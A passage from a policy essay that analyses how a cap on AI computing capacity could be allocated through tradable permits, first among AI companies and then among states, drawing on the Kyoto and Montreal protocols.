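This market would have only five traders, and the largest would hold 28% of the permits. It would therefore be far more exposed than emissions trading to the problem Hahn described, in which a dominant firm distorts the permit price.

Companies could also withhold permits to hurt competitors. The newcomer's 100,000 permits are worth $500 million a year, about 7% of the value of OpenAI's allocation. If OpenAI thought the newcomer might take more than $500 million of its business, it would do better to keep the permits than to sell them. A power company that hoards permits also hurts its rivals, but they can usually buy from someone else. In the AI permit market, all five sellers have a similar reason to refuse.

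The companies also do business with each other. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents chips to both. A company could offer a customer cheap permits in return for a long rental contract, and outsiders would find it hard to tell what the permits had cost.

### When one large user is worse than five smaller ones

A tonne of CO2 warms the climate equally whoever emits it, so it does not matter for the climate if one company buys all the permits. But "compute is not harm", as Christoph puts it. The danger from AI may depend on the size of the largest training run, so it could matter if one company bought all the compute permits.

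An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 30% utilisation, one permit therefore allows about 1.9 × 10²² operations over a year. OpenAI could use its whole grandfathered allocation for a single run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If it bought all 5 million permits, it could do a run of 9.4 × 10²⁸, three and a half times as large, under the same cap.

No company would use all its compute on one model, but the example shows what trading can do. Christoph sees the market's ability to move scarce compute to its most valuable uses as an advantage. But the value to the buyer may include the profit from dominating the industry, which benefits no one else. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, even without a market in permits. A ceiling on each training run would limit the largest models, but it would not stop one developer from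 controlling most of the industry.

### Better algorithms

If a compute cap is meant to limit capability, it becomes looser every year, because better algorithms get a more capable model from the same compute. An emissions cap doesn't loosen in this way, because a tonne of CO2 does the same damage however much electricity a power station gets from it.

If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the government would have to cut the 5 million permits to 1.7 million after one year and 560,000 after two to keep the cap equally strict. OpenAI's grandfathered allocation would fall from 1.42 million to about 160,000 in those two years.

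*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need compute to test their ideas. The paper catalogues past innovations and calculates how many of them researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes. Doubling or halving the cap made relatively little difference.

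*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar criticism of rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. Such thresholds may need very frequent updates, and they predict risk poorly because they don't account for how widely people use a model. Developers have also been shifting compute from training to running models, so a cap on training alone would not cover a growing part of what makes models capable.

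Companies should receive a share of the permits issued each year rather than a fixed number. If the law gives OpenAI 1.42 million permits a year, the government will face a claim for compensation whenever it tightens the cap. If the law instead gives OpenAI 28.4% of whatever the government issues, the company will have much weaker grounds for complaint. The Acid Rain Program's ratchet worked on the same principle.

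### Other ways to share out the permits

The table compares five methods in their first year, with the price still at $5,000. The newcomer again needs 100,000 permits.

| Method | OpenAI's free permits or refund | Newcomer pays | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | $7.1 billion | $500 million | nothing |
| Full auction | nothing | $500 million | $25 billion |
| 80% free, 20% auctioned | $5.7 billion | $500 million | $5 billion |
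| 5% reserve, the rest grandfathered | $6.8 billion | nothing | nothing |
| Consignment | $7.1 billion | $500 million | nothing |

A newcomer pays the same price for permits under an auction as under grandfathering. But in an auction, the seller has no reason to keep it out, and the newcomer's competitors have to pay too.

Permits could instead be auctioned, with limits on how many each company may hold. The leading developers could probably afford to buy their permits from the start, as power companies did in the north-eastern United States. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so $7.1 billion for permits would add 14% to that cost.

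With five main bidders, though, each can hold its bids down to keep the price low. A minimum price would help, as would a limit on the share of permits any company may hold, but the right limit is hard to choose. A 25% limit would still let four companies buy every permit. A 15% limit would leave at least 1.25 million permits for others, since the five developers could hold at most 75% between them, but OpenAI could then run only 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what it had at the end of 2025.

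The regulator would have to count related companies together. For example, SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor in 2026, and Cursor's staff now develop models with SpaceXAI.

Suppose companies get 80% of the permits free in the first year, and the share falls by 20 percentage points a year until it reaches zero in the fifth. The five developers would receive free permits worth $50 billion in total, compared with $125 billion if all the permits were free for five years.

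The end date might be moved, as the Commission has proposed for the 2034 date for steel and cement. A short timetable would be easier to defend for compute. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre's hardware loses its value over about six years, so most of the investment that free permits are meant to protect would be worth nothing after that.

A 5% reserve for newcomers would hold 250,000 permits, enough for two and a half companies of the size in the example. In the EU, existing utilities were behind most new power projects. To avoid a similar result, a compute reserve would need to exclude companies that already hold permits, along with their subsidiaries. It would also have to forbid resale, or a start-up could claim free permits and sell them to the company that rents it chips.

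A reserve of permits for newcomers would allow them to run chips but wouldn't supply the chips, so it would help very little if chips are scarcer than permits.

Requiring AI companies to sell their free permits at auction, as California's utilities must, would deal with hoarding, because newcomers could buy from an open market instead of asking their rivals. But under this consignment rule the companies would still keep the windfall, because, unlike utilities, they have no regulator supervising what they charge.

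It could also distort the bidding. If OpenAI sells 1.42 million permits and buys back the same number, a higher price costs it nothing, while the newcomer pays more. A small compulsory auction might be enough to keep the market open to newcomers. The Acid Rain Program withheld 2.8% of its permits for auction. The same share here would be 140,000 permits, more than the newcomer needs.

A regulator could give more free permits to companies with better safeguards. For a company with a million permits, a 10% change in its allocation would be worth $500 million a year. That would be a strong incentive to improve safety, but also to influence the assessor. EU benchmarks cause fierce disputes even though steel is easy to weigh, and there is no equally simple measure of safety.

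Permits could depend on the share of compute that a company spends on safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that an accord between six AI and chip companies commits them to monitor their models but sets aside no compute for this research. The paper proposes shares that change once models reach an observable level of capability. It also considers safety research that makes models more capable, which would still count towards a company's safety share. A minimum standard for every permit holder would leave less to argue about than a score that decides how many permits each one gets.

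*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would authorise large training runs only for developers that submit to oversight, and nobody could trade the licences. The threshold would start at 10²⁶ FLOP and rise over time so that it affected only a few systems. Any developer that met the conditions could get a licence, so there would be no fixed number of licences to divide and no baseline of past use.

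If a government did limit the number, licences would stop one company from buying up everyone else's rights. But a company with little use for its licence could not sell it to one with a better use, and a newcomer could enter only when the regulator revoked a licence or issued a new one. Giving a fixed number of such licences to existing developers would be the most rigid form of grandfathering.

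### The case for giving some permits away

Companies with long contracts have the best claim to free permits. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents most of its compute on such contracts, and that one analyst describes five-year terms as typical. Suppose OpenAI has committed to pay $12,300 a year for each of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and a cap then cuts the market rent by $5,000. Under an auction, OpenAI would pay $7.1 billion for 1.42 million permits and lose another $1.6 billion by subletting the chips it could no longer run. With grandfathered permits, it would lose only the $1.6 billion. A newcomer with no contracts would pay the lower rent from the start.

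That loss is temporary, and higher prices for AI would offset some of it. Hepburn, Quah and Ritz's formula roughly estimates the compensation the industry as a whole would need. The Herfindahl index for the five companies' shares of compute is 0.22, so free permits for at most 22% of past use, or about 27% of the 5 million, would keep total profit unchanged. They designed the formula for industries like cement, and it should use shares of sales, which may differ from shares of compute. Still, it suggests that giving away all the permits would be far too generous.

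Free permits might also persuade companies to accept a cap, as they probably did with emissions. AI developers may need less persuading than polluters did, because a cap would protect them from new competitors. But there are only a few of them, each with a lot at stake, so they could organise against a cap more easily than thousands of scattered firms could.

Speed may be the strongest argument for allocating permits by past use. If a government thought it had to act within weeks, it could collect last quarter's cloud bills from five companies and issue permits in proportion. An auction would take longer, because the government would first have to write rules against collusion and choose holding limits for a market that had never existed. It could issue the first year's permits by past use and prepare an auction in the meantime. The law would have to make those permits expire at the end of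 the year, because the companies holding them would have the money and the motive to ask for more.

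## How could a compute cap be divided among states?

If the United States capped only its own AI companies, developers elsewhere could keep growing. Several states could share a cap instead, but they would first have to agree on how much computing each may use. Two environmental treaties divided a limit among states by past use. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, gave some countries far more permits than they needed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nearly eliminated the most harmful ones.

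### Kyoto and the year 1990

Each developed country that joined the Kyoto Protocol agreed to limit its emissions for 2008–12 to a negotiated percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. It received one tradable permit for each tonne the limit allowed.

By 1997 the economies of Russia, Ukraine and much of eastern Europe had shrunk, and so had their emissions. Russia and Ukraine still got permits equal to their 1990 emissions. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 60 million in 1997. A limit at the 1990 level gives it 40 million spare permits a year without any effort to cut emissions. If it sells them, the buyers can emit 40 million tonnes more than their own limits allow. Critics called such spare permits "hot air".

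*Ex-post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) estimates the hot air at 2.22 billion tonnes a year, or 18.5% of the base-year emissions of the 36 participating countries. Those countries had promised a combined cut of 4% and achieved 24%. Without the hot air, their promise would have been equivalent to a cut of 22.5%.

The surplus did less damage during 2008–12 than these figures suggest. Even without it, the participants together would have had to cut only another 32 million tonnes, because emissions had also fallen in other countries. The surplus would have mattered far more if the United States and Canada had stayed in, because without it that larger group would have been short of permits by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year.

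The surplus also earned its owners much less than forecasters had expected. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* valued Russia's and Ukraine's spare permits at $22–170 billion in its central scenario. Without the United States, the surplus roughly matched the shortfall everywhere else, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Russia and Ukraine could have kept the price up only by holding permits back. Persson and Azar (2003), in *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, doubted that governments would pay billions for permits that cut no emissions. According to Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*, all the eastern European sellers together earned a few billion euros, and the price of a permit fell from €13 in 2008 to less than €0.50 in 2012.

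The permits Russia received under its generous baseline may have helped win its consent to the treaty, but they don't seem to have been enough. The treaty could take effect only if it covered 55% of developed countries' 1990 CO2 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so once the United States withdrew, Russia could block the treaty alone. Russia ratified it in 2004, arguably because the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

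Governments found it harder to take back surplus permits than to grant them. Countries could carry unused permits into the next period, and Carbon Market Watch (2012) estimated that by 2012 they had up to 13 billion, almost three times the EU's yearly emissions. At that year's conference in Doha, governments let countries use their own surplus but restricted purchases of other countries' surplus. They also limited each country's new permits to its average emissions in 2008–10. This rule affected Ukraine most, because its proposed limit was 81% above its 2008–10 average. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected that the conference had ignored them and questioned whether they would take part.

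Countries also bargained over which emissions to count in the baseline. Australia, where land clearing was a large source of emissions in 1990, used a clause that added those emissions to its base year. This raised its permits by an amount equal to 31.6% of its base-year emissions.

### Montreal and the year 1986

The Montreal Protocol also based its initial limits on past use. From mid-1989, a developed country could not consume more chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, than it had in 1986. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, much as H100-equivalents weight chips by speed. The limit fell to 25% of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from essential uses.

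The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made two exceptions to the baseline. One let a country add the output of factories that it had already begun to build or contracted for, if they were in its national legislation before 1987, it finished them by the end of 1990, and its consumption stayed below 0.5 kilograms per person. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants.

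Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got ten more years to comply. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country of 100 million people that used 10,000 tonnes in 1986 could therefore triple its consumption to 30,000 tonnes before the limits began. A future baseline normally rewards growth without limit, as cement companies showed in 2012, but here the per-person ceiling limited the reward.

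The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch to substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every UN member state has now ratified the treaty.

The most important difference between the Montreal Protocol and Kyoto may be that Montreal's limits eventually fell to zero. When every country's limit falls to zero, a generous baseline has value for only a few years, so countries have less to fight over, and any surplus disappears. It also helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that they had substitutes to sell. Montreal's members could also tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, provided that it included majorities of both the developing and the other countries, while Kyoto's members had to negotiate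 new targets for each period.

A compute cap would probably not fall to zero, so states would care much more about their shares than they did in Montreal.

### Is past use a fair claim?

Luc Bovens is one of the few philosophers who have defended grandfathering, in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people who work unowned land can make it their own if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Bovens applies this to the atmosphere. Industrial countries began to use it when there was plenty for everyone, and they built economies that depend on it. Once the atmosphere's capacity becomes scarce, latecomers have a claim too, but the earlier claim need not end immediately. This would justify a larger share for developed countries, at least for a while.

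In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014), Carl Knight bases his argument on sharing burdens fairly, not on property. Suppose two equally rich countries must both reach 4 tonnes of emissions per person. The one that emits 10 tonnes now has to change its power stations, houses and transport much more than the one that emits 5. If burdens should be roughly equal, the higher emitter has a claim to some extra permits. Knight treats past emissions as one consideration among several, and thinks they matter most when dividing permits among rich countries. A poor country's needs could easily outweigh them.

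Supporters of equal shares reason that nobody made the atmosphere, so its capacity to absorb emissions should belong equally to everyone. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain made this argument in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). Henry Shue argued in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) that countries that gained by imposing costs on others without their consent should now carry a heavier burden. On this view, grandfathering gives the most permits to the countries that should carry the heaviest burden.

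Simon Caney also rejects grandfathering in *Justice and the Distribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009), but he rejects equal shares too. Emissions are only a means to things people want, such as warm homes and transport, so Caney thinks it a mistake to divide them separately from everything else that affects how well people live. Elsewhere he points out that many past emitters are dead and many did not know they were doing harm, which makes it harder to charge their descendants.

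### From the atmosphere to chips

Some of these arguments become stronger when the resource is computing capacity, and others lose much of their force.

Locke's point about labour is stronger for compute than for emissions, because companies designed the chips, paid for them and put them in data centres, whereas nobody built the atmosphere. But his condition that enough must remain for others is harder to meet, because chip factories cannot supply everyone who wants to buy, and the United States has deliberately stopped some countries from buying. Owning a machine also does not settle how much its owner may use it, just as car owners still have to obey speed limits.

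Knight's argument holds for compute, but only temporarily. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, around 70% of it is less than a year old. A country that had to switch off new data centres would lose a lot of money. But if the hardware loses its value over about six years, as Epoch AI assumes, the claim to compensation shrinks over the same period.

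The case for equal shares depends on why the cap exists. If governments limit computing because too much of it would endanger everyone, states are dividing the amount that the world can safely run, which nobody made, even though people make the chips. An American data centre then imposes risk on an Indian in much the way that an American power station does. This argument hardly applies if the purpose is to save electricity.

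Historical responsibility is the principle from emissions policy that applies least well to compute, because past computing leaves behind nothing like the CO2 from 1950 that is still warming the planet. It may leave a powerful model, though, and the countries that have such models keep the benefit under a cap.

Caney's objection applies almost unchanged to compute. A person in Kenya can use a model that runs in Oregon, so a right to run chips is a poor measure of who benefits from AI. A country with unreliable electricity might gain more from cheap access to models, or from money, than from a right to run chips.

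### Four ways to divide 50 million permits

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If capacity has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be around 50 million at the end of 2026. The example therefore caps the total at 50 million, and each permit allows a country to run one H100-equivalent for a year.

The shares of present capacity come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The shares of population and economic output come from rounded UN and IMF figures.

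| Rule | United States | China | Rest of the world | US permits for each Chinese permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacity | 36 million (72%) | 5 million (10%) | 9 million (18%) | 7.2 |
| Population | 2 million (4%) | 8.5 million (17%) | 39.5 million (79%) | 0.2 |
| Economic output | 13 million (26%) | 8.5 million (17%) | 28.5 million (57%) | 1.5 |
| Half capacity, half population | 19 million (38%) | 6.75 million (13.5%) | 24.25 million (48.5%) | 2.8 |

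The choice of rule matters far more to the United States, whose share ranges from 4% to 72%, than to China, whose share ranges from 10% to 17%. China would get the same number of permits by population as by output, so it could offer to accept a division by output, which would give the United States many more permits than a division by population. If the treaty measured output at purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates, China's share would be about 20% and the American share about 15%.

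Under the population rule, the United States would have to switch off 34 million of its 36 million H100-equivalents or buy permits for them. At the invented price of $5,000 a permit from the previous example, buying the permits would cost $170 billion a year. Under the even mix, it would cost $85 billion. These sums are only about 0.5% and 0.3% of American economic output, but Congress would have to agree to pay them to foreign governments, including China's.

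The rest of the world has most of the people and few of the chips, so it gains most from any rule other than allocating by present capacity. But interests differ within this group. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has large data centres and a small population, so it might side with the United States.

### Counting what each country has

If permits were allocated by present capacity, each state's share would depend on how capacity is measured. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about Epoch AI's data, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11% when it measures capacity by electric power. If there were 50 million permits, China would receive about 9 million based on its share of chips, but about 5 million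 based on its share of computing power.

Epoch AI's shares also include all chips that have arrived since 2022, some of which may no longer be running. The shares are based on where chips are located, but whoever controls them may be in another country. An American company's data centre in Malaysia could therefore count towards either country's baseline.

Much of China's capacity is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the data are opaque. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power at the time. Epoch AI traced both how chips left legal supply chains and how dealers resold them in China, and the two methods gave overlapping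 results.

If a third of the chips behind the 10% figure are smuggled, leaving them out would cut China's share to about 7%. American negotiators would object to rewarding smugglers. But if smuggled chips earn no permits, China has a strong incentive to hide them, and hidden chips are a bigger danger to the treaty than a few extra permits. A treaty could count any chip that a country declares by a set date and lets inspectors see.

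The choice of baseline date also affects each state's share. The United States received 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. A baseline that used only those six months would give it 3 million more of the 50 million permits. A clause for data centres under construction, like the Montreal clause for factories, would also help the United States. If the treaty counted another year of growth at the present rate, with 78% of it in the United States, the American share would rise from 72% to about 76%. The Montreal clause was a modest correction for the Soviet Union, but a compute clause could have a larger effect because the capacity under construction could exceed all the capacity already running.

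### When one side held down the other's baseline

American export controls are partly why China's share of compute is so small. Allocating quotas by present capacity would make this temporary disadvantage last. The equivalent in emissions trading would be Firm A persuading the government to ration Firm B's coal during the baseline year, then proposing to allocate permits by past emissions.

Nobody knows what China would have bought without the controls. One rough guide is its 17% share of world output, which would give it 3.5 million more permits than its present capacity would. But China's government has also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, so the controls don't explain the whole gap. American officials could also argue that they imposed the controls for security reasons, and that a treaty should not give China what the controls denied it.

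Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Because the gap may grow, China would want an early baseline if permits were based on past use, while the United States would gain from a later one.

Once negotiations began, each export licence would also affect the baseline. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. A million H200s equal about a million H100-equivalents. Adding them to China's stock would raise its share of the world total, now 50 million, from 10% to almost 12%. This would give American officials a reason to delay the licences until after the baseline date, and Chinese companies a reason to buy chips they did not need. Setting the baseline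 date before the talks began would avoid this, as it would for companies.

A treaty could also follow the Montreal Protocol and give a country that is behind at the start a later baseline, with a ceiling. China might, for example, grow until it reached 17% of the total, while the others stayed within their limits. American critics would see that as helping a rival to catch up. Montreal's members could be generous because a refrigerator factory in China was no military threat to them.

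### Is there a rule both sides would accept?

In his review *Plan A by AI 2040*, Peter McCluskey sees no natural point of agreement between a limit per person and one based on how much compute each country already has. People who cannot easily bargain often settle on an option that stands out, such as an equal split. Here two options stand out, and each side would choose the one that suits it.

McCluskey argues that a per-person limit on robots would shrink China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers. The positions are reversed for compute, where the United States is ahead. This suggests a bargain that McCluskey does not consider, in which both countries accept present shares of both robots and chips, so that China keeps its lead in robots and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The two leads may not be worth the same, though, and McCluskey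 would leave robots out of the main deal for a year or two, which would rule out the exchange.

A growing cap could make agreement easier. An emissions cap has to shrink, so one country's gain is another's loss, but a compute cap might rise slowly. Suppose the treaty starts with present shares and moves in equal steps to the even mix over six years, while the total number of permits grows by 12% a year. The American share falls from 72% to 38%, but the total almost doubles to 99 million. The United States would end up with 37.5 million permits, slightly more than the 36 million it started with, without having to switch anything off along the way. If the cap doubled every year, as in Rodriguez and Cox's account of Plan A, the United States could move to the even mix after one year and still have 38 million permits.

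In climate negotiations, supporters call a gradual move from shares based on past emissions to equal shares "contraction and convergence". This fits compute fairly well, because the arguments from Locke and from the cost of change for allocating by past use are strongest at the beginning, and six years is about how long the hardware keeps its value. But if the total must stay frozen for safety, the United States loses 17 million permits on any path to equal shares.

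States could also limit compute without dividing a cap among themselves. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets the same ceiling on each training run in every country, so there are no national shares. They acknowledge that this gives up America's technological lead. The country that is ahead loses more under an identical rule, so the United States might resist even a treaty with no historical baseline. They reply that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only around six months.

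Any rule has to satisfy the United States first, because a cap without it would leave 72% of the computing power uncovered. That is twice the share of emissions that the Kyoto Protocol lost when the United States withdrew. The United States can therefore insist on something close to present shares, regardless of the philosophical arguments about how to divide the cap. China has less computing power to withhold, but a treaty without it would be worth little to the United States.

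### Shares for states, then permits for companies

Once states have their shares, each could decide how to distribute them at home, as EU members did with emissions permits. Under Kyoto, they accepted a joint cut of 8% and divided it among themselves, so that Germany had to cut its emissions by 21% while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%. Each government then drew up a national plan that gave permits to its companies.

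This arrangement makes a treaty simpler because negotiators need to agree on only a few national totals. Each government can then choose whether to auction permits or give them away.

It also repeats a problem from the early years of EU emissions trading, when no government wanted to charge its own industry for permits that a neighbour gave away. If China gave free permits to Alibaba and Huawei, American developers would demand the same. Paying for permits would not necessarily make the American developers run fewer chips, but it would leave them less money for research than their Chinese rivals. The EU eventually solved this with common rules for all its members, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept such rules from each other.

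Some domestic schemes would not keep allowances within a country's share of the cap. Bornstein and Bedi's formula gives companies more allowances as their output grows, so a government would have to scale down all the companies' claims to match its total, as Congress did with the ratchet.

If each state auctioned its permits and paid its citizens a dividend, as in Plan A, the payments could still be very unequal between countries. At $5,000 a permit, the 50 million permits would be worth $250 billion a year. With present shares, the auctions would raise about $516 per person in the United States, $18 in China and $7 in the rest of the world. If states divided the permits by population, everyone would get about $30.

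A compromise could follow the EU's division of auction revenue, which is mostly by past emissions but sets aside a tenth mainly for poorer countries. If the compute treaty divided 90% of the permits by present capacity and 10% by population, the United States would get 32.6 million permits instead of 36 million, a loss of 9%. The rest of the world would get 12 million instead of 9 million, a gain of a third.

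Rich states could offer poorer ones benefits other than permits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers sharing computing power and data, access to AI systems, or money. A state could receive these only if it followed the treaty's safety rules, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped to bring in developing countries. Sharing computing power is the riskiest of the three because it can spread dangerous capabilities. Money avoids that problem and lets the recipient choose how to spend it. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use any of these benefits to pressure weaker ones, which is a reason to write the payments into the treaty instead of leaving them to yearly budgets.

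### Should states be able to trade?

With present shares, countries would have little need to trade at first, because each would have as many permits as chips. With equal shares per person, the system would depend almost entirely on trade. The United States would be 34 million permits short, while China would have a surplus of 3.5 million and the rest of the world a surplus of 30.5 million.

If states could not trade, the United States would run 2 million H100-equivalents, China 5 million and the rest 9 million. The world would use 16 million, less than a third of the cap, until other countries built data centres or bought the idle American chips. If states could trade, the United States might buy all the spare permits, which would return world use to 50 million. The sales would make poorer countries richer but would not slow AI development. The spare permits would work like the surplus emissions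 permits known as "hot air" under the Kyoto Protocol, although negotiators would have created these deliberately.

China might refuse to sell permits to the United States at any price if it thought that American AI threatened its security, and the United States would probably refuse to sell to China. Large holders could also limit their sales to raise the price, as economists feared Russia and Ukraine would do with emissions permits.

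The *Montreal Protocol* let countries transfer production rights as long as their combined output stayed within their combined limits and they notified the treaty's secretariat. Originally, one of the two countries also had to be a small producer, with less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986, but members later dropped this condition. A similar condition for compute would let Kenya sell permits to either superpower but would stop the superpowers from trading with each other.

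A treaty would need to limit purchases too, or one superpower could buy up the small countries' permits. At Doha, governments limited each country's purchases of other countries' old surplus permits to 2% of its own earlier permits, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto’s Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)*. A 2% limit would let the United States, which would have 19 million permits under the even mix, buy 380,000 more.

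Limits on each country's compute fail if companies can get round them by moving their machines abroad. Microsoft could build a data centre in India, use Indian permits and serve American customers from it. India would gain jobs and tax revenue, and inspectors would have a new site to watch, but an American company would control the computing. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count chips towards the quota of the country whose companies control them, or limit how much computing foreign companies may do in each country.

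Sellers also need reliable records. Ukraine had so many spare permits that it lost little by approving dubious projects that earned credits for sale abroad. For projects to reduce one industrial gas, it chose the least demanding baseline available, while France, which had few spare permits, chose a much stricter one. UN reviewers found Ukraine's emissions records incomplete, and for several months the country lost the right to transfer credits. A government with millions of unused compute permits would have just as little reason to check how many chips its buyers were running.

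Small countries would need a way to pool their permits even if the treaty banned sales. If permits were divided by population, Estonia would get about 8,000 of the 50 million, far too few for a large data centre, while the EU would get about 2.7 million. The Kyoto and Montreal protocols let groups such as the EU meet their limits jointly, and a compute treaty could do the same.

Saving permits for later years is riskier with compute than with emissions. Suppose a country gets 5 million permits a year and leaves them unused for three years. If it can save them, and has enough chips, it could run 20 million H100-equivalents in the fourth year, perhaps to train a single model. Members of the Kyoto Protocol spent years arguing over permits left over from the first period. Compute permits that expired every December would prevent such a surplus.
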